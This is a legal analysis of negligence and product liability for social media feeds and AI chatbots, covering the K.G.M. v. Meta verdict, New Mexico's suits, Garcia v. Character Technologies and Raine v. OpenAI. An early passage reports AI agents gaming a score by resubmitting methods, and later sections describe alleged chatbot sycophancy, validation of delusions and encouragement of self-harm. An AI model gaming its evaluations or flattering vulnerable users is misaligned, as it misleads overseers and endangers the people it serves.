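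In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. That is impressive for so little data, though the unfinished version had already had some safety training.

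Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o followed an update that added a new reward signal. A careful developer would have to repeat its tests after every substantial update. It would also need tests for harms that develop slowly, since the audits of the small models ran for at most five turns and a delusion can build over weeks.

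Developers should be cautious about leaving this work to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that automated safety research can look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The risk is lower where an independent test determines whether a fix worked, as it did here. Even so, the monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

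Warnings cost almost nothing, so under Hand's formula even a small expected benefit justifies one. They work best when the reader can act on them. A parent who learns that autoplay keeps children awake can switch it off, but a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" does not help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

### Can a whole industry be careless?

A defendant may reply that none of its competitors took the precaution either. Hand addressed this argument in a 1932 opinion, which Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces in shortened form. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed a forecast that should have sent them to shelter. Only one shipping line made a practice of supplying radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice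 is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The case is a little weaker than that famous phrase suggests. Hand noted that some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom against them. He had to decide only that the careful tugs were right and the others too slow. In *Carroll Towing*, though, he cited an 1843 decision that went further by holding a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, even though that was the custom in Provincetown Harbor. The Second Circuit still left open in that case whether custom should decide if an attendant could go ashore at night. Custom is sometimes strong evidence of what care requires, but a court can reject it.

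Courts treat custom similarly in product defect claims. The driver of a Toyota pickup blamed his accident on its lack of electronic stability control, and the jury heard that no manufacturer then fitted the system as standard on pickups. Justia's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018) reports that the jury found for Toyota and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. But the court held that a manufacturer facing strict liability cannot use custom to show that it acted reasonably. A product may have "precisely the same safety features" as its competitors and still be defective, according to the decision as quoted in the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast* (2018). New Mexico's jury instruction, *13-1408. Strict liability; evidence*, likewise treats compliance with industry customs and standards as "not conclusive" evidence.

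Another law firm, Tyson Mendes, distinguishes custom, or "what is done", from the state of the art, or "what can be done". Playing videos automatically all night is custom if every platform does it, but if one platform then introduced a working night-time limit, it would show that the others could too.

Another reason to give custom less weight here is that children do not pay for their feeds and cannot compare the risks of different ranking formulas. Custom is a good guide to reasonable care when customers can see a danger and pay extra to avoid it, because careless firms then lose business. When users cannot do this, platforms that all sell advertising may settle on the same careless design without any of them losing customers.

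Published technical standards could eventually supply a better benchmark, but the ones Choi examined in 2024 were too vague. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety and fairness, but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A company could follow it faithfully without testing for sycophancy. A jury could apply a standard that specified which tests to run and what results were good enough.

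### Does negligence suit AI developers?

Under the negligence standard that Choi describes, everyone who builds AI models, expert or hobbyist, has to know what a reasonable AI developer would know. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, but nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research. This rule is workable for sycophancy, because developers would have to know about the widely recognised risk of training on users' ratings, but not about every new simulation.

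Choi is less sure that ordinary reasonable care is the right standard. Software engineers have argued for decades about what counts as good practice and still disagree. AI developers may find it easier to agree, since there are fewer of them and they use similar methods. If they don't, Choi suggests judging them as courts judge doctors, who are usually not liable if they follow an established practice, even a minority one. That would protect honest disagreement about training methods. It would also let the industry set its own standard, which Hand refused to allow, and it seems a poor choice for features that make money by keeping people online. In a longer article, *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) prefers strict liability for the immediate future and expects courts to move to a fault-based standard later.

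Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible. According to an abstract in The ALI Adviser, negligence also takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. This is an advantage over a rule that ignores benefits, but only if jurors can estimate them.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes harm more often than people and AI systems doing the same thing do as a group. Counting injuries this way would avoid much of the argument about conduct. The test works well for driving, where accidents per mile can be compared. It is much harder to apply to a feed, because no human does the same job for hundreds of millions of people.

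Selbst raises the most serious doubts, writing about people who use AI tools, such as doctors, rather than the companies that build them. These tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor often cannot tell an insightful recommendation from a wrong one. If it was reasonable to use the tool, the doctor cannot be at fault for missing an undetectable error. The injured patient then recovers nothing unless the court imposes strict liability.

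That argument is persuasive about the doctor, who sees one patient at a time. But a developer can compare thousands of predictions with what happened afterwards, which may reveal an error that is invisible in a single case. Selbst also accepts that the general kind of harm from a diagnostic tool is foreseeable. Negligence usually requires no more foresight than that, so the developer of a chatbot does not have to predict which sentence will hurt which user.

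Sometimes a developer can make an error visible to the doctor too. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Those patients did die less often in the data, probably because they sought help sooner and received emergency treatment, so sending them home because of the rating would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed the problem because they had built the model so that people could inspect its reasoning. A doctor would recognise that mistake but might not know how to judge a link between pneumonia and skin cancer. Building a model that people can inspect is a useful precaution, but experts will catch only the errors that conflict with what they already know.

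Selbst also doubts that a settled idea of good practice will develop, because companies keep their data and failures secret, the technology changes quickly, and a tool trained on one hospital's patients may fail differently at another. Secrecy is the strongest of these objections, because outsiders learn about a fault like GPT-4o's only if the company explains it or a court orders disclosure. Differences between sites matter less for a feed or chatbot that one company runs for everybody. A court can also find negligence where no custom exists, as in the case of the tugs that lacked radios in 1928.

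When users can't check an output, the developer's own precautions matter more. A developer that knows doctors can't verify a recommendation can't reasonably rely on them to catch errors, and telling them in the manual to use their judgment will not prevent many injuries. The hospital is still responsible too. Selbst objects to letting professionals escape their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer", and a hospital can ask for test results before it buys a tool and watch for errors afterwards. Staff at Duke University's hospitals learned from experience how to use a system for detecting sepsis, so what counts as careful use may become clearer with time.

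## What have courts and juries decided about social media feeds?

By early November 2026, young people and their families had filed thousands of suits over the design of social media feeds, but only one had produced a verdict. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. Meta has since faced far larger payments, but they come from settlements and from New Mexico's claims under other laws, so the *K.G.M.* verdict remains the main evidence of how jurors apply negligence to a feed.

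### The plaintiff's case

K.G.M., whose lawyers called her Kaley in court, is from Chico, California. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 (Huamani and Ortutay, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, 2026), though Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she joined Instagram at 11. Her lawyer said she used Instagram for as long as 16 hours a day (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*, 2026). She sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok in 2023, and Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

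Kaley's lawyers blamed notifications and beauty filters as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". She testified that she would run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, while comparing herself with others and using filters to change how she looked. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), she said that cyberbullying upset her but that staying away from the apps felt worse, so she kept scrolling. If the jurors believed this, her hours on Instagram were poor evidence that she enjoyed it.

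Judge Carolyn Kuhl's instruction to disregard the content of the posts and videos was hard to apply to some of the testimony, because Kaley would have experienced content and design features together. For example, a notification is a design feature, but it can bring a child back to read a cruel comment, which is content.

Her lawyers used Meta's own documents to show that it wanted young users. One contained the line "we must bring them in as tweens". According to a memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Meta's minimum age was 13. The lawyers also cited YouTube's goal of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016.

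The memo about 11-year-olds makes it hard for Meta to deny that it could foresee children using Instagram, and a designer has to guard only against foreseeable uses. The billion-hour goal shows that YouTube wanted to increase viewing time, but not that it knew anyone would become ill. Kaley's lead trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued in closing that internal documents also showed senior officials at both companies knew their products were harming young people.

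Testifying on 18 February, Mark Zuckerberg denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them and said it focuses on their value to users. If people were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" His question assumes that people stop using what harms them, but people who say they are addicted are claiming that they can't stop. Two jurors, including the foreperson, later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he appeared to change parts of it.

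### The defence

Meta mainly disputed causation. Its lawyers pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her father's departure when she was 3. They said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems and nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction.

This was a serious argument, but under the substantial-factor test a troubled home life was not enough to clear Meta unless it made the jurors doubt that Kaley would have been any healthier without Instagram.

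YouTube argued that it is a video platform, closer to television than to social media. According to its data, Kaley had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since Shorts launched in 2020. YouTube might have won with that evidence if she had complained only about infinite scroll, but her lawyers also blamed autoplay, and she had started using YouTube years before Shorts existed.

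Both companies described their safety tools. Google's lawyer listed YouTube Kids, parental controls, notification limits and "quiet hours", and stressed that users ultimately control their devices. Lanier called the tools "band-aids". They could help a family that finds them and turns them on, but a 6-year-old is unlikely to limit her own notifications.

### The verdict form, question by question

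The jurors received the case on 13 March and deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's form for Meta and to the same seven on its *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

| | Question, in shortened form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform? | Careless design |
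| 2 | Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Causation |
| 3 | Did it know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors using it in a foreseeable way? | Foreseeable danger |
| 4 | Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger? | Hidden danger |
| 5 | Did it fail to warn adequately? | Missing warning |
| 6 | Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely? | Careless silence |
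| 7 | Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Causation |

The first two questions concern negligent design, and the other five concern failure to warn. Jurors had to go on to Question 3 however they answered Question 1. They could therefore have found that the companies designed their apps with reasonable care and still held them liable for failing to warn of a danger.

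Question 1 does not name a feature, so ten jurors could agree that Meta had been careless while disagreeing about whether the fault lay in the scrolling, the notifications or the failure to keep out children under 13. Designers therefore can't tell from the verdict which feature to change to avoid a similar one.

A civil verdict in California requires the agreement of nine of twelve jurors. The jury in Kaley's case split 10 to 2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and how to divide them. One more dissenter on the damages would have left Kaley without an award.

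The jurors set her compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required the two companies' shares to add up to 100% and had no line for Snap, TikTok or her family, so the 70% does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness.

The $3 million also covers both negligent design and negligent failure to warn. If an appeal court upheld only the finding on warnings, nobody could tell how much of the money was for that failure. Kaley could still argue for the full amount, since either finding was enough for the jurors to award damages.

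Because the jurors also found malice, oppression or fraud, they heard further argument that afternoon about punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Kuhl told them that shareholders' equity was about $217 billion at Meta and $415 billion at Google's parent company. Meta's lawyer argued that the company had not tried to harm users. After about 40 minutes, the jurors added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, bringing the total to $6 million.

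Meta's punitive damages come to about a thousandth of 1% of its equity, too little to deter it unless many more plaintiffs win. The two jurors who spoke to reporters said the jury reached the $6 million by estimating what an average person might earn, considering what Kaley had been through and the kind of job she can hold now. That is a sensible way to compensate someone, but it has little to do with the amount needed to change Meta's behaviour.

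### The judge's review and the appeals

Both companies asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. YouTube also argued that the evidence did not support punitive damages, as KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports.

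On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. According to MediaPost, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and made a similar finding about YouTube. She also rejected the companies' defence under Section 230, the US statute that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, because in her view the statute does not address their design choices. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represents Kaley, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" at Meta for minors' safety.

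The substantial evidence standard requires only that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence, even though another reasonable jury might have decided differently.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July. These notices only start the appeals, and the companies make their arguments in later filings. No appeal court had ruled on the verdict by early November.

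Appeal judges usually defer to jurors on the facts, such as whether Instagram harmed Kaley, but decide questions of law for themselves. The largest of those questions is whether federal protections for online content and speech should have kept her case from a jury. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes one scenario in which the trials "get entirely vaporized". Goldman has long defended Section 230, one of those protections, but he is right that the companies could still end up owing nothing, because even strong evidence would not save Kaley's verdict if the law barred her claim.

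### New Mexico's case against Meta

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta's platforms harmed children. The jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). That works out at $5,000 per violation.

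This was a consumer protection case about whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, and no individual child had to prove that Instagram had made her ill. A company that designed its feed carefully could still lose such a case if it lied about the remaining risks, and a company with a dangerous feed might win if it was frank about the danger.

In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. He likened the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer, and that these features contributed to depression, eating disorders and other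 harms.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, which brought the total in the case to $942 million. He also ordered warnings, hidden "like" counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

Judge Biedscheid did not restrict Meta's autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he thought restricting only Meta would harm the company, because its competitors use the same features. Judge Hand's refusal to let an industry's habits excuse carelessness concerned liability, whereas Biedscheid had already found Meta liable and was choosing a remedy. His concern about fairness is understandable, but he allowed Meta to keep using features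 he had blamed for harming children.

In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a separate $25 billion penalty on Meta after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data without their consent. The penalty does not belong in this tally because the case concerned deception, not engagement design. Meta has said it will appeal.

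### The settlements

The largest settlements were with the states. Twenty-nine of them had brought a joint case against Meta in federal court, and the first four went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. The judge had arranged for an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta had tried to appeal before the trial, but on 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, ruled that it had no jurisdiction at that stage. The court did not decide whether Meta's design was unlawful.

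Meta settled several days into the trial, a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. On 26 August the judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with the 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). That month Meta reached agreements with nearly every state and US territory, worth up to $18 billion in all (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). It also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

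No other user's case reached a verdict. R.K.C.'s case was due for trial in the summer, but Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and R.K.C. then dropped the claims against Meta without a settlement. Kuhl combined the next two cases, in which S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Both settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. by 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. The first school district chosen for trial had already settled with all the companies.

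A company may settle because it expects to lose, but Kitson (2026) notes in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that settling also limits legal fees and possible penalties, keeps executives off the witness stand and keeps internal documents out of public view. Given how the K.G.M. jurors reacted to Zuckerberg, Meta may have wanted to keep him out of court. R.K.C. withdrew without a settlement from Meta, so the outcomes don't show that every claim against Meta was strong.

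### Why these results bind no other court

A jury decides one dispute on the evidence it hears and doesn't have to explain its decision. The March verdict determined what Meta and Google owed Kaley, subject to appeal. Another jury could hear about the same autoplay setting and find it reasonable, without either jury making a legal mistake.

Other judges may find Kuhl's rulings persuasive, but they don't have to follow them. A published decision by California's Court of Appeal binds trial courts throughout the state, so the appeals could change the law more than several further trials would.

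Later plaintiffs might still try to use Kaley's victory, because courts sometimes prevent a defendant from contesting an issue it has already lost against someone else. But California courts don't treat a judgment as final for this purpose while an appeal is pending. Even after the appeal, each new plaintiff would have to prove that the apps had harmed her. Meta's lawyer made a similar point in opposing a combined trial for S.J. and K.D.B., calling theirs "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

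A company can usually settle a lawsuit without admitting fault. The federal judge did not have to decide whether Instagram's design was negligent when she approved the states' deal with Meta. Meta has to keep its promises about teenagers' accounts, but those promises don't bind TikTok or Snap.

The K.G.M. verdict matters to other plaintiffs mainly because it helps set the value of their claims. Hers was a bellwether trial, a test trial whose outcome guides the settlement or trial of many similar cases. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) explains that such trials show lawyers how strong their evidence is and what the remaining cases are worth. Michigan Public reported about 2,000 related suits. If each were worth $6 million, the companies would owe about $12 billion.

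The true figure could be much lower, because some plaintiffs used the apps less than Kaley did or have weaker evidence of harm. School districts' losses are also different in kind. MLex reported that eight more bellwether trials were still to come in Los Angeles when the jury returned its verdict in March. Their verdicts would give lawyers a better basis for valuing the remaining claims than a single award that passed by one vote.

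## Does the same reasoning apply to chatbots?

Judge Kuhl told the jurors in K.G.M.'s case to disregard the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen, because other people had made them. That instruction would make little sense in a chatbot case, because the company's own model, not a third party, writes every reply. Sycophancy also exists only in the words, so jurors would need to consider the replies to tell whether the chatbot flattered anyone.

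A conversation with a chatbot is also private. Thousands of people may see a cruel post on Instagram, and any of them can report it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply. The reply depends on what the user has just typed and sometimes on what they typed weeks ago. This helps plaintiffs show that a harm was foreseeable, since a person who describes their despair to a chatbot gives the company a much clearer warning than one who scrolls through a feed. But it makes testing harder, because a developer cannot check in advance a reply that the model will write for one person.

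### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleges that he became addicted to the app and came to feel he was in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that some of the conversations were sexual.

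In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) to go ahead, including negligence, failure to warn and strict product liability. She was ruling on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

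Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have ruled out strict product liability. Earlier courts had refused to treat the ideas in a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book as products. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a man struck by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. Garcia objected to what the chatbots wrote, but also to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway followed the distinction in the earlier cases, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

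That distinction works well for a missing age check but is much less clear for human mannerisms, which consist of words, such as "uhm" and, allegedly, chatbots' insistence that they are real people. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, but a plaintiff could make the same argument about almost anything a chatbot writes. A court could instead ask whether the developer could have changed the behaviour in every conversation without suppressing a particular idea, as it could by training the chatbot to admit that it is a machine.

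The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and people on social media without explaining why the similarity mattered. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

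FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The critics are right that a reader can get ideas from a sentence whoever or whatever composed it. But Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected until the defendants made a better argument or the court had more evidence.

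Her ruling on duty matters more for negligence. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, and Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of Sewell. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. Conway found that releasing Character.AI to the public was enough to create this duty. Garcia had alleged that Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, and that in 2021 Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its safety and fairness policies.

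Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally or recklessly inflicted emotional distress on Garcia because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for this claim, and Garcia was neither the target of the conduct nor present when it happened. The dismissal was therefore not a finding that the defendants had merely been careless.

The court refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

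### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing, which is essentially a claim of carelessness. They amended the complaint in October, and their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) said the new version "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

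The new allegations concern OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes three versions.

| In force from | What the guidelines told ChatGPT to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not change or quit the conversation |
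| 12 February 2025 | Take "extra care" and try to prevent imminent harm; never encourage or enable self-harm, which was no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The Raines allege that OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. According to their lawyers, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. They attribute the increase to the February change, though a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more whatever the guidelines were.

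OpenAI changed its guidelines on purpose, but that does not mean it intended to hurt anyone. TIME (2025) reported that the family's lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Such disregard is closer to recklessness than to intent. Proving it could still increase the damages, because California's definition of malice includes willful and conscious disregard of others' safety.

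The guidelines can also be read more innocently. The 2022 version covered requests for harmful content, and a teenager who says he wants to die isn't obviously asking for any. A flat refusal might leave him more alone, so a careful designer could have preferred a chatbot that listened and suggested help. But a careful designer who told a chatbot not to leave these conversations would also have tested how it behaved in long ones.

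The complaint's strongest point is that missing test. It alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards almost entirely with single questions, and that the model scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later published results from multi-turn conversations, the score was 73.5%. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and said it had learned this "over time". The Raines have evidence of recklessness if OpenAI learned this before Adam died, and even if it learned later, they can still argue that an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

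They also allege that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright. If so, OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse firmly and could have made it refuse the most dangerous requests about suicide while still letting it discuss the subject.

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update is of limited use to the Raines because the company began releasing that update almost two weeks after Adam's death. The Raines have to prove that the earlier version was also defective.

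OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about repeatedly reaching out to people in his life. The referrals are evidence of care. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of a crisis while the conversations continued, and a jury could reasonably ask why its response didn't change as the warning signs accumulated.

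### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The Raines' suit is now one of the coordinated California cases known as JCCP 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, covers twelve cases: *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Irwin*, *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. One judge oversees evidence-gathering and legal rulings before trial, but each plaintiff must still prove their own case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank objected.

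Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked the court to coordinate the first eight cases. According to the lawyers' summary, five concern deaths by suicide, including those of two minors, and three come from living adults who allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders.

| Claim | What it alleges | Which of the first eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | ChatGPT was defective in its design and its warnings | All |
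| Negligence | OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly and failed to warn users | All |
| Unfair business practice | OpenAI broke California's law on unfair competition | All |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's conduct caused a relative's death | The five involving a death |
| Negligence per se | OpenAI broke a criminal law meant to protect people | *Fox*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Shamblin* |

In a claim of negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness, which normally makes the plaintiff's case easier to prove. This kind of claim may be harder for the four families, because they rely on California's ban on *deliberately* aiding or encouraging suicide. They would have to prove that the act was deliberate, which ordinary negligence does not require.

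In all eight cases, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o. They criticise its memory of personal details, human mannerisms, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. These are not equally convincing as defects. Constant availability may help someone who is frightened at three in the morning, and memory saves users from repeating themselves. The plaintiffs have a better argument about the features in combination, because a system that had a record of weeks of despair could have used it to detect a crisis but allegedly did not.

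More suits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law filed four suits that week and expects them to join the coordinated cases.

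Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, and Florida had sued in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not, so these cases resemble New Mexico's first claims against Meta more than K.G.M.'s case. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

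### Is ChatGPT a service?

The National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

California trial judges have disagreed about whether similar software is a product. Kuhl ruled that social media platforms were not products. In *Neville v. Snap*, another California court let parents argue that Snapchat was a defective product after their children bought fentanyl through it and overdosed. According to Tech Policy Press, the court cited a 1940s case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which a judge observed that consumers no longer have the means or skill to check whether a product is sound. That reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot, because a buyer who could check a bottle for cracks has no way to inspect a language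 model.

If courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, the strict-liability claims fail. OpenAI could still lose the cases on negligence, because a company can provide a service carelessly. K.G.M. won on negligence alone.

### Did the user misuse it?

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

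Misuse is a good defence when nobody could have expected it, but a company that forbids a use in its terms has usually foreseen it. The Raines' lawyers also cite an interview in which Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. He gave the estimate after the family sued, and it does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of those people. But it makes it difficult for OpenAI to describe such conversations as an unexpected misuse of its product.

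OpenAI would have a better argument against a user who worked hard to defeat its safeguards, but the strength of that argument would depend largely on how much work it took. The states allege that some of the safeguards are easy to get around, and a reasonable designer should expect people to find easy workarounds.

### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

A defendant may accept that its product was carelessly designed but argue that someone's later decision was the legal cause of the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such a decision. Plaintiffs reply that the risk of suicide is what made the design careless. If a developer should have guarded against its chatbot encouraging suicidal users to kill themselves, it makes little sense to excuse the developer because a user did so. This argument is especially strong when the user was a child, or an adult whose judgment the chatbot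 allegedly helped to impair.

Deliberate violence against someone else is harder to attribute to a chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank is suing on behalf of Adams' estate in the coordinated cases, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and convinced him that she was trying to kill him.

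OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because the two suits overlapped. He refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that a design that encourages delusions and harm to others may not be the same as one that encourages delusions and self-harm. He did not decide whether either claim was sound.

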